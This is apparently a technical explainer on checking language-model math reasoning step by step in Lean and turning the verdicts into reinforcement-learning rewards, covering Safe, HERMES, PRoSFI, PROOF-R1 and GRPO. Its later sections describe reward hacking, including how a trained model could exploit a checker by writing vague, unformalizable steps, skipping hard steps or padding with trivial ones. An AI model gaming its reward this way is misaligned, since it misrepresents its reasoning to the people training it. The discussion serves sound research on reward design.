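# Checking a language model's reasoning step by step in Lean to reward it

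## Background: rewarding reasoning, and what Lean can check

Step-level formal verification checks a language model's mathematical reasoning with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A software pipeline splits a solution in ordinary language into steps, translates each step into a small theorem in the proof assistant Lean, and runs automated provers on the theorems. Researchers want the results mainly for training. Training for mathematics usually rewards a model when its final answer is right, regardless of its reasoning. Checking each step would let researchers reward the reasoning as well.

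### Right answers and wrong steps

Language models solve mathematical problems better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues called such a series of steps a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its reasoning written out, the model wrote two steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

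Reinforcement learning can make such reasoning much stronger. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek used this method to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. A program compared the model's answer with the known one, and a second reward, with the same weight, covered the format of the response. DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

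An outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones. Suppose a problem gives the equation 2x + 6 = 16 and asks for |x|, the absolute value of x. A model writes: "Subtracting 6 gives 2x = 10. So x = −5. So |x| = 5." The second step is wrong, since x is 5, but |−5| is also 5, so the final answer is right and the solution earns the same reward as a correct one.

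How often this happens depends heavily on the problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one model to right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison of how training methods affect this, also on GSM8K. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, at best 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. These figures are rough. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both human raters had to see the mistake, and rise to 22.8% if only one did.

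Harder problems seem to make things worse. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted solutions in which a small model trained on an outcome reward reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The |x| example above follows one of their types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model had not checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In another 21 cases, the right expression appeared with no derivation. They suspect that the model recalled the answers in these cases from memory. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with these unexplained jumps, and for 63% of the problems with other flaws.

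They also tested leading models from 2025 on 32 questions for which the small model's correct answers had all come from bad reasoning. They found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. These are not general error rates, because they chose questions likely to produce flawed solutions, and both models are now old.

Further training on outcomes does not reliably remove the problem. *FAPO* (2025) reports that flawed solutions with right answers persisted throughout training. It says these shortcuts speed up progress early on, when the model cannot yet produce sound solutions, but may hinder it later. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) also reports that, on the examples its models failed to learn, the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor during training. A language model graded this reasoning, so the finding depends on the quality of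 that model's judgment.

### Process rewards and where their labels came from

A process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps in a solution. Researchers have mostly computed it with a process reward model, a neural network that reads a solution in natural language and scores each step. The network has to learn from steps labeled as good or bad, and for several years the main difficulty was getting those labels.

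People wrote the first step labels. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, and had labels for 1,560 solutions after cleaning the data. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024). Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Annotators labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were misleading or unhelpful but technically valid.

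Two reward models each chose from 1,860 generated solutions to every test problem. The one trained on step labels chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favored step labels. Step labels are expensive, however, because annotators must understand the mathematics, and fewer people can label harder problems.

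In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps without human annotators. They had a language model continue the solution several times from each step and checked the final answers. Under their "hard" rule, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Their "soft" rule scores the step by the share of continuations that do. They used the hard rule, with eight continuations per step, to label about 440,000 solutions. Reinforcement learning with the resulting process reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on step labels.

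The method needs a lot of computation, and it measures whether a step can lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. In the |x| example, a continuation from "So x = −5" will very probably end with |x| = 5, so the wrong step gets a good label. A capable model can also correct an earlier mistake, which likewise gives the wrong step a good label. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K and found 86% agreement with four continuations. Agreement fell as they added more, which makes sense under the hard rule because each extra continuation gives a bad step another chance to reach the right answer. *SPARE* (2025) reports 87.3% agreement for its own version of the method on GSM8K but only 76.4% on MATH, both from small hand-labeled samples.

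Human labels and sampled continuations remain in use, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also lists automated judges, usually other language models. All three normally provide training data for a neural reward model. DeepSeek declined to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. In this behavior, called reward hacking, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs the reward's designers never meant to encourage. A mechanical checker is attractive partly because it should be harder to exploit.

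### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs, together with a program that checks them. Most mathematical work in it draws on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Here is the correct version of the second step in the |x| example:

```lean
theorem second_step (x : ℝ) (h : 2 * x = 10) :
    x = 5 := by
  linarith
```

The parentheses after the name hold the theorem's assumptions, that x is a real number and that 2x = 10. The second assumption is a hypothesis labeled h. The goal, x = 5, comes after the colon. The proof follows the word "by" and consists here of one tactic, a command that builds part of a proof. This tactic, `linarith` from Mathlib, searches for a proof by linear arithmetic and finds one. If the goal were x = −5, as in the faulty solution, this search and any other would fail, because the hypothesis does not imply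 that goal. Lean would also block the unchecked division that Mang and colleagues saw so often. The equation x · x = 2 · x does not imply x = 2, since x could be 0, so no proof exists without the added hypothesis x ≠ 0.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, because the goal may follow even if the tactic was too weak to prove it.

When a tactic succeeds, its proof must still pass the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check on every proof. Tactics can be long, complicated programs and may contain mistakes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust them, because a tactic must produce a proof in the kernel's own language, which the kernel then checks. If the kernel accepts the proof, the goal follows from the hypotheses together with the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. One of those axioms may stand for a missing proof,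 because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in its place. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem to detect this.

The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. Within one week in July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that would have let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one (*Lean 4.32.1*, 2026; *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). An honest attempt at a small algebraic theorem is unlikely to run into such a bug. Still, the Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a stricter procedure, which can run several independent kernels.

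Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. This is a larger gap, and it lies outside the kernel. For example, someone who writes the theorem `1 / 2 = 1 / 3` may have fractions in mind, but Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers by default. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so both sides are 0 and Lean accepts a proof.

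A Lean statement can look faithful to a step and still leave out the step's error. Mang and colleagues give the example of a flawed solution that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which happens to give the correct value, 1/4. A translator who writes this step as the equation 16/64 = 1/4, over the rational numbers, gets a true theorem with an easy proof, so Lean never checks the invalid rule. To expose the error, the translation would have to state the rule as a general claim about digits, which is false.

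### Rewarding the steps that pass

In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed applying this machinery to ordinary chains of thought. A language model translates each step into a Lean statement, with what the solution has already established as hypotheses and the new claim as the goal. A prover, which is a language model that writes Lean proofs, then tries to prove the statement, and the result is the step's verdict. The approach needs no reference answer, but it depends on the steps being small. Most provers of the time could not prove a whole competition problem in Lean, while a single inference is usually much easier.

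To use this as a process reward, a training program gives the model credit for steps that pass. The usefulness of the reward depends on how much of a typical solution Lean can check and how the program treats the steps Lean can't check. Liu and colleagues considered Lean well suited to algebra and number theory but less so to geometry and combinatorics. Some sentences in a solution also contain nothing to prove, because they only announce a plan or repeat the problem. Treating uncheckable steps as wrong penalizes sound reasoning that is hard to formalize, but ignoring them can let errors through.

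How much the answers matter depends on how the verdicts are used. Liu and colleagues used them for best-of-N selection, which means sampling several solutions, checking them all, and keeping the one with the best score. They combined Lean's verdicts with the scores of an existing process reward model because Lean checks whether the steps so far hold, while a Math-Shepherd-style reward model estimates whether they will lead to the right answer. A wrong verdict here leads to at most one bad choice, and no model is trained on it. But the pipeline has to run on every candidate solution each time someone asks a question.

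Using the verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning means the checks need to run only during training, but it makes errors more dangerous because the model changes in response to what earns the reward. If the pipeline tends to pass vague steps, or skips steps of a certain kind without penalty, training is likely to produce more of them. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate at the end.

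Lean's verdicts can also serve as labels for training a separate verifier, in place of human annotations like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labeled about 152,000 steps this way in *LeanPRM*. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' setup, one model writes each step in ordinary language and in Lean at the same time. The trained verifier reads only the ordinary language, so it can judge steps that have no Lean version, but it will also have learned from any mistakes in the labels. *LeanPRM* focuses mainly on proofs, where the Math-Shepherd method can't be used because a proof has no final answer for a continuation to reach.

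## How one step is translated and checked

Liu and colleagues' system, Safe, checks a solution after a language model has finished writing it. In *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the model pauses while writing to submit a step to a checking tool, and reads the result before it continues. The two systems follow much the same procedure but differ in a few choices that affect what a verdict means.

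For example, a model is asked to find a positive integer n such that n² + n = 56. It writes four steps.

1. Let us factor the equation.
2. It becomes (n − 7)(n + 8) = 0.
3. So n = 7 or n = −8.
4. Since n is positive, n = 7.

A faulty version has the same first two steps and then jumps to "So n = 7". The answer is right, but the solution omits the reason for discarding −8.

### Splitting the solution and finding its claims

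Liu and colleagues tried two ways of splitting a solution into steps. Cutting at every period or line break is simple, but it produces many fragments and can split a number at its decimal point. They preferred to have a language model split the solution, using correct PRM800K solutions already divided into steps as examples. Their instructions forbid the model to change or omit anything, even if the solution is wrong, because correcting a step would hide the error from the checker. If the program can't read the model's output, it splits the solution at periods and line breaks instead.

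The next task is to decide whether a step contains a claim, which Step 1 does not. In Safe, the model that writes the Lean statements also makes this decision, and it answers "False" instead of writing a theorem when there is nothing to check. Its instructions allow this answer for any simple and intuitive step, but every numerical operation must be checked, however trivial. "False" can therefore mean either that the step contains no claim, as in "let us factor", or that it contains a real claim that the model treated as obvious.

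HERMES leaves both tasks to the model solving the problem. According to the tool's description, the model should submit each critical step separately, along with the variables, assumptions and earlier results that the step depends on. Steps that the model doesn't submit get no verdict.

### Writing the Lean statement

A translator, usually another language model, now has to turn the step into a theorem. (Some later systems have the solving model write Lean alongside its prose, or check structured records in place of Lean proofs.) Good translations of steps 2, 3 and 4 could look like this, with proofs already filled in:

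```lean
theorem factored (n : ℤ) (h : n ^ 2 + n = 56) :
    (n - 7) * (n + 8) = 0 := by
  linear_combination h

theorem two_cases (n : ℤ) (h : (n - 7) * (n + 8) = 0) :
    n = 7 ∨ n = -8 := by
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h with h1 | h2
  · left; omega
  · right; omega

theorem positive_case (n : ℤ) (hpos : 0 < n)
    (h : n = 7 ∨ n = -8) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers and ∨ for "or". The goal of `factored` becomes a hypothesis of `two_cases`, whose goal becomes a hypothesis of `positive_case`.

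The translator has to choose a type for each variable, and a choice that looks reasonable can be wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 7 is 0. A translator might declare n a natural number because it is a positive integer, but the equation (n − 7)(n + 8) = 0 would then hold for every n from 1 to 7 and would no longer imply that n = 7.

Choosing the hypotheses is harder. If the translator leaves `0 < n` out of step 4, a sound step becomes impossible to prove. If it adds `0 < n` to the faulty step, the goal `n = 7` follows and the step passes. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the purpose of the check, because the conclusion follows from the problem but the written argument omitted the reason.

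Safe shows its translator the problem and all the earlier steps, and lets it pick out what the new step needs. HERMES adds a memory of the steps Lean has proved. For each new step, it retrieves the three stored steps most similar in meaning and passes them to the translator as possible hypotheses. Failed steps stay out of the memory, but they can still enter the statement, because the solving model also writes its own list of assumptions with each submission and can include an unproved claim.

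The translator can also do part of the reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step concludes that the original price was $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and the proof has to derive 36 from that. The factor 0.4 is correct, but the translator worked it out from "60% off", so the Lean check might have missed a mistake in the solution at that point.

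Ospanov and colleagues give a better example, in which a step counts the outfits that someone can make from 5 shirts, 6 pairs of pants and 8 hats. Their translator represented the clothes as three finite sets and set the goal of proving that the set of combinations has 240 members. If it had written 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 instead, Lean would have checked the multiplication but not whether multiplying was the right way to count the outfits.

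### Compiling and translating back

At this stage the statement has `sorry` in place of a proof, and the checker tries to compile it in Lean. Compilation catches misspelled names, wrong syntax and expressions of the wrong type. For example, if n were a natural number, the goal of step 3 would not compile, because −8 is not a natural number. Liu and colleagues found that models mixed up Lean 4 with the older Lean 3, so they listed the main differences in the instructions.

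When a statement doesn't compile, the translator tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total in Safe. Retries were rare. Liu and colleagues averaged 1.02 attempts per step while building a collection of 30,809 statements.

A statement that compiles may still have the wrong meaning. To catch this, HERMES has a model translate the Lean statement back into English, and the solving model judges whether the result is equivalent to the original step. If it isn't, HERMES tries a new translation, up to a limit of four in the main experiments. With this test in place, failed translations accounted for more than 60% of HERMES's inconclusive checks when it allowed only one attempt, and 10% or less when it allowed more. Safe does not include this back-translation test.

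Translating back should catch a missing hypothesis or a changed number fairly well, but it could miss subtler errors. The natural-number version of step 2 would probably come back as "(n − 7)(n + 8) = 0", which looks identical to the original because the difference is in how Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers.

### Searching for a proof

The checker can now try Lean's automated tactics, which take little compute, and a prover, which takes more. HERMES uses both. Safe relies on a prover, but the prover's proofs call the same tactics. Some tactics are decision procedures, which in principle settle every statement of a certain kind, while others search and may miss a proof that exists.

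The simplest tactics do calculations. `ring` proves equations that hold in every commutative ring (roughly, wherever the usual rules of addition and multiplication apply), such as (n − 7)(n + 8) = n² + n − 56. According to Mathlib's documentation, it rewrites both sides in a standard form and checks that they match. It can't prove step 2, which holds only because of the hypothesis n² + n = 56, so the proof above uses `linear_combination` instead. As the Mathlib Manual's *Algebra* explains, this tactic takes a combination of hypotheses chosen by the proof's writer and by default leaves the remaining calculation to `ring`. Here the combination is just h. According to Mathlib's documentation, `norm_num` can prove equations and inequalities between expressions made only of numbers. It also has a simple method for proving that a number is prime.

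`linarith` works on linear equations and inequalities, in which variables never multiply each other. It adds the negation of the goal to the hypotheses and looks for a contradiction. The Mathlib Manual's *Automation* says that in theory it proves every true goal of linear arithmetic over the rational numbers, but not over the integers. For instance, 2x + 4y = 5 has rational solutions but no integer ones, because the left side would be even. According to Mathlib's documentation, `linarith` calls an outside routine to find the contradiction, then rebuilds the result as an ordinary Lean proof.

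`nlinarith` extends this method to some nonlinear goals. According to Aniva (2024), it differs from `linarith` by one extra stage of preparation, which adds the fact that each square in the problem is at least zero and multiplies pairs of inequalities to get new ones. It then runs `linarith` on the enlarged collection. The extra facts are often, but not always, enough to prove competition-style inequalities.

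`omega` is for linear arithmetic over integers and natural numbers, including division and remainders by fixed numbers. The Mathlib Manual says it is "not yet a full decision procedure". `omega` can split a hypothesis that contains "or" into cases, which is all that step 4 needs. If n = 7, the goal holds immediately, and if n = −8, the hypothesis 0 < n gives a contradiction.

Two other tactics are general-purpose. `simp` rewrites the goal with library lemmas marked as simplifications, and `aesop` searches for a proof by applying a set of registered rules. Both depend heavily on which lemmas and rules the library provides.

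De Moura and Kim Morrison developed the newest tactic, `grind`, which arrived in Lean 4.22. It runs several engines on a shared collection of facts, so one engine can use an equation found by another. Its integer engine is complete for linear integer arithmetic, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic*. Another engine, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)*, turns polynomial equations into rewriting rules. In step 2, it could use n² + n = 56 to replace n² with 56 − n. The expression (n − 7)(n + 8), or n² + n − 56, then reduces to 0, so `grind` should prove this step without a hint. `grind` is a poor choice for problems that require thousands of case distinctions, according to the Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic*. HERMES ran on Lean 4.9, which did not include `grind`.

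When `grind` fails, it prints diagnostics that can look like a counterexample. The Lean Language Reference gives the example x · x ≥ 0, which `grind`'s integer engine can't prove because it treats x · x as a variable unrelated to x. The output assigns 0 to x and −1 to x². No integer x satisfies both, so a checker that treated the output as a refutation would reject a true statement. `nlinarith` can prove the same goal because it first adds the fact that the square is nonnegative.

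Provers can combine these tactics and supply the intermediate ideas. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the step to prove is that |x + 4||x − 1| + |x + 4||x + 5| is zero exactly when x + 4 = 0. The proof splits into cases by the signs of the three expressions inside the absolute values, then finishes with `simp` and `nlinarith`. In Safe, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can write up to 16 proofs for each statement, and it needed 6.97 attempts on average. HERMES uses a later model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with up to four attempts and a Lean time limit of 60 seconds.

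### Trying to disprove a step

If the search finds no proof, Safe stops and returns "not proved", which can mean a wrong step, a bad translation or a weak prover. To get more information, HERMES also attempts to prove the opposite in parallel. The faulty step from the example shows why it matters how the opposite is defined. In the code below, ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "implies".

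```lean
-- The faulty step: true for n = 7, false for n = -8
theorem too_soon (n : ℤ) (h : (n - 7) * (n + 8) = 0) :
    n = 7 := by
  sorry

-- Only the goal negated: true for n = -8, false for n = 7
theorem goal_negated (n : ℤ) (h : (n - 7) * (n + 8) = 0) :
    n ≠ 7 := by
  sorry

-- The whole statement negated
theorem statement_negated :
    ¬ ∀ n : ℤ, (n - 7) * (n + 8) = 0 → n = 7 := by
  intro claim
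  have bad := claim (-8) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at bad
```

The hypothesis allows n to be 7 or −8. The goal n = 7 fails for −8, and its negation n ≠ 7 fails for 7, so no prover can prove either of the first two theorems. The third can be proved because a single counterexample disproves a claim about every integer. The proof applies the claim to −8 and obtains −8 = 7, which `norm_num` shows to be false.

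A checker that negates only the goal would thus return "not proved" for the faulty step, while one that negates the whole statement could return "refuted". Ospanov and colleagues describe their prover as negating the goal, but their algorithm negates the whole formal statement, which is better for finding gaps like this one. The two versions often agree, as in the earlier example where a solution concluded from 2x = 10 that x = −5. The hypothesis allows only x = 5, so Lean can prove x ≠ −5 directly.

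A refutation establishes only that the Lean statement is false. If the translator omits `0 < n` in step 4, n = −8 refutes the Lean statement even though the original step was sound. A refutation is still more informative than a failed proof search, because it rules out a weak prover as the explanation.

The two systems report their results differently:

| Verdict | Safe | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Reported | Reported as "correct" |
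| Refuted | Never attempted | Reported as "incorrect" |
| Not proved | Reported | Reported as "verification failure" |
| Not formalized | Reported | Also reported as "verification failure" |
| Nothing to check | Reported | The model doesn't submit the step |

The merged category causes little trouble in HERMES, where the model revises a step if it is refuted and continues more cautiously if the check is inconclusive. For a reward, it is more useful to distinguish steps that could not be expressed in Lean from steps that were not proved in 16 attempts.

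### What a chain of proved steps proves

Checking each step separately can establish the final conclusion. Let P stand for the conditions of the problem, and let C₁, …, Cₖ be the conclusions of the steps that claim something. If Lean has proved, for each step i, that Cᵢ holds whenever P and some or all of the earlier conclusions C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁ hold, then the final conclusion Cₖ holds whenever P holds.

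The proof is by induction on the steps, for any fixed values of the variables that satisfy P. The first step has no earlier conclusions to use, so its theorem gives C₁ from P alone. If C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁ all hold for these values, then every hypothesis of step i is true, so its theorem gives Cᵢ. Therefore Cₖ holds.

Lean can carry out the same argument by feeding each theorem into the next:

```lean
theorem whole_solution (n : ℤ) (hpos : 0 < n)
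    (h : n ^ 2 + n = 56) : n = 7 :=
  positive_case n hpos (two_cases n (factored n h))
```

This works because each conclusion exactly matches the next hypothesis and n is an integer throughout. Safe and HERMES check their statements one by one, without this last test. One statement could treat n as an integer and the next as a real number, and both could pass. A result derived under a temporary assumption, such as "suppose n is even", holds only in that case, so a later step may use it only there unless the solution also proves it for odd n.

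The condition also requires a proof of every earlier conclusion that a step uses. Suppose a model wrongly factors the equation as (n − 8)(n + 7) = 0, then continues "so n = 8 or n = −7" and "since n is positive, n = 8". Each of the last two steps follows from the one before it, so a checker that accepts earlier claims as hypotheses will reject only the factoring, even though the final answer is also wrong. A stricter checker that accepts only proved conclusions as hypotheses would reject all three steps. The first checker locates the error more precisely, but the second better shows how much of the solution still holds.

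The combination of a false claim with the original problem can be worse. Contradictory hypotheses prove anything:

```lean
theorem nonsense (n : ℤ) (h : n ^ 2 + n = 56)
    (bad : (n - 8) * (n + 7) = 0) : n = 100 := by
  have h2 : 2 * n = 0 := by linear_combination h - bad
  have h0 : n = 0 := by omega
  rw [h0] at h
  norm_num at h
```

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2n = 0, so n = 0, and the first equation becomes 0 = 56. Lean then accepts a proof of n = 100 or any other goal. Automated tactics are good at finding such proofs because several of them look for contradictions. According to the Lean Language Reference, `grind` makes "no operational distinction" between premises and conclusion, so it can succeed without using the step's conclusion.

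This can happen with a claim that looks harmless. One formalized step that Ospanov and colleagues give as an example is about the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. It assumes that 24ⁿ ends in 6 for every even natural number n. That is true for positive even n, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, which is even, and 24⁰ = 1. The assumption is therefore false, and the statement would be provable whatever digit its conclusion named. A checker can look for this problem by trying to prove a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the step's proof is no evidence that the step is correct, but if it fails, the hypotheses may still contain a contradiction that the prover missed.

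Even when the hypotheses are consistent, a proved step may not be useful. From n² + n = 56, a model could derive n² + n + 1 = 57, then n² + n + 2 = 58. Each step would pass without bringing the model any closer to a solution.

The chain also proves an implication in only one direction. For example, squaring both sides of √x = x − 2 gives x² − 5x + 4 = 0, so x = 1 or x = 4. Each step follows from the one before, so every solution is 1 or 4. But 1 is not a solution, since √1 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1. If the model ends with "the solutions are 1 and 4", the translator has to also state that both numbers satisfy the equation. If it states only that every solution is 1 or 4, Lean will prove the statement and the wrong answer will pass.

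## Turning verdicts into a reward

A checker returns a list of verdicts, but reinforcement learning needs numbers. The rule that converts verdicts into numbers determines which solutions the model learns to imitate, and a poor rule can reinforce bad behavior even if every verdict is correct.

### Four reward rules

Suppose a solution has n steps that each make a claim. Let vᵢ be 1 if Lean proves step i and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong.

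The all-steps rule pays only for a right answer in which every step passes:

R = a × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

The share rule pays the fraction of steps that pass:

R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The first-failure rule counts only the steps before the first one that fails. If that is step j, then

R = (j − 1) / n

and R = 1 if every step passes. The share and first-failure rules ignore the final answer, so a training program would normally combine them with an outcome reward. Otherwise a model could earn full marks for a list of true statements that never answers the question.

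For example, if only step 4 fails in a ten-step solution with the right answer, the solution earns 0 under the all-steps rule, 0.9 under the share rule and 0.3 under the first-failure rule.

The remaining approach, separate credit, applies each verdict only to the tokens of its own step instead of adding the verdicts up. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. In the example, training would encourage the other nine steps and discourage step 4.

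### What GRPO does with the reward

If solution i in a group has the reward rᵢ, GRPO gives it the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

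Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, combined GRPO with a version of the all-steps rule called PRoSFI. Their model solves logic problems in ordinary language and then lists its steps as structured records. Each record gives a conclusion in formal notation, the earlier statements it depends on, and the logical rule it uses. Lean or another automated prover checks every record, and the answer earns one of four rewards:

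- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step does not pass
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right
- 0 in all other cases

PRoSFI samples eight answers per problem, but groups of four are enough to show the effect:

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer fully verified | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.425 | 0.342 | 1.68, −0.37, −0.37, −0.95 |
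| No answer fully verified | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

A right answer with one uncheckable step earns 0.3 in both groups. Training makes it less likely in the group where another answer is fully verified, and more likely in the group where none is. More generally, when every answer has the right format, a 0.3 answer has a positive advantage only if wrong answers outnumber fully verified ones by more than 3.5 to 1. PRoSFI therefore mostly encourages right answers on hard problems early in training, then discourages those that contain an unverified step once fully verified answers become common.

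Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a group whose only rewards are 0.3 and 0.1 has the same advantages as if the rewards were 1 and 0. So when no answer in the group is fully verified, the Lean checks have no influence, and PRoSFI is identical to an ordinary outcome reward except in how it treats format errors.

PRoSFI checks each step but gives one reward for the whole answer, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. If nine steps pass and one fails, all ten get the same advantage. An answer with one failed step also gets the same reward as an answer with ten failed steps. Over many samples the model can still learn which kinds of step tend to make an answer fail, and PRoSFI did make its model's reasoning much sounder. But the training signal doesn't identify the faulty step, even though the checker has found it. Chen and colleagues leave assigning credit more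 precisely to future work.

### Crediting individual steps

With separate credit, the advantage of a token has two parts:

A(token) = A(whole answer) + λ × A(step that contains the token)

The constant λ sets how much the step verdicts count compared with the outcome.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, combined this with a first-failure rule. Their model writes proofs directly in Lean, so the steps are tactics and need no translation. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. They subtract the share of the group's proofs that succeeded from each score, then add the result to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

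If half of the proofs in a group succeed, the step part of the advantage is 0.5 for a tactic in a successful proof. In a failed proof, it is −0.55 for a tactic before the error and −0.6 from the error onward. Training therefore discourages a sound tactic in a failed proof almost as strongly as a faulty one.

Both design choices seem to help a little. With 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 59.2% of MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. It solved 58.2% when Kim and Yun dropped the first-failure rule, and 57.8% when they spread the credit over all the tokens of a tactic. These gaps are not much larger than the standard deviations between evaluations, which were 0.5 to 0.7 points.

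Kim and Yun justify the first-failure rule by noting that everything a model writes after an error continues from an invalid beginning. The argument is weaker for solutions in ordinary language, because a sound step may fail due to a bad translation into Lean, and later steps may not use the failed one.

Tracking which steps depend on which avoids part of this problem. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems with PROOF-R1. This system checks steps with an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Each step names the earlier statements it uses, and it can pass only if each of those statements is a premise or has itself passed. A wrongly rejected step therefore still causes the steps that rely on it to fail, but it doesn't affect the others.

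PROOF-R1 scores every step separately. A step earns 0 if the program cannot read it, 0.1 if it is readable but does not follow, 0.3 if it follows but misapplies its stated rule or makes no real progress, and 1.0 if it passes every test. Zhang and colleagues then subtract the average score of recent steps that used the same logical rule, because some rules are harder to apply correctly than others. This should also discourage the model from sticking to easy rules. They divide a step's advantage evenly among its tokens, so a long step counts no more than a short one.

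Their outcome reward also gives credit or blame only to the steps that led to the final answer. The program finds these steps by tracing back from the answer through the statements that each step names. A true but unused remark gets no reward for a right answer, although it can still get one for being valid.

### Steps that Lean cannot express

These rules need a pass or a fail for every step, including steps the translator cannot express in Lean. The next table applies the share rule to a ten-step solution in which six steps pass, one fails and three have no formalization. The last column gives the condition under which a model earns more by writing a step too vaguely to be translated than by writing it precisely.

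| Treatment of the three steps | Score | When vagueness pays |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed | 0.60 | Never |
| Count each as half a pass | 0.75 | The precise step would pass less than half the time |
| Count them as passed | 0.90 | Whenever the precise step might fail |
| Leave them out of the average | 0.86 | The precise step would pass less often than the other checked steps |
| Ask a model judge | 0.60 to 0.90 | The judge is more lenient than the Lean pipeline |
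| Give each a learned weight w | 0.60 + 0.3w | The precise step would pass with a probability below w |

Counting these steps as failed never rewards vagueness, but a model can respond by omitting a hard step. The next step then has to cover a wider gap, and it passes if the prover can bridge that gap without help. The model can also replace a geometric argument with coordinates and algebra, which are easier to formalize. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so it rewards this switch but doesn't reward doing badly on geometry problems as a whole. The switch is harmless when the algebra is manageable, but some problems have a short geometric solution and a very long algebraic one.

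PRoSFI is even stricter. If its program cannot extract the formal statements, the answer scores 0, which is less than a wrong answer in the right format. This is reasonable for its logic problems, which come with a formal version of every premise. In ordinary mathematics, the same rule would give 0 to many good solutions.

Counting uncheckable steps as passed avoids penalizing geometry, but it makes the safest way to write any doubtful step one that Lean can't check. A neutral score is a compromise that gives the model a reason to keep the steps it is fairly sure of checkable, but still encourages it to be vague about the rest.

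If steps that Lean could not check are left out, a solution with one trivial step that passes and nine steps too vague to check gets a score of 1.0. Under the all-steps rule, leaving a step out has the same effect on the score as passing it, because it removes a factor that could have been 0.

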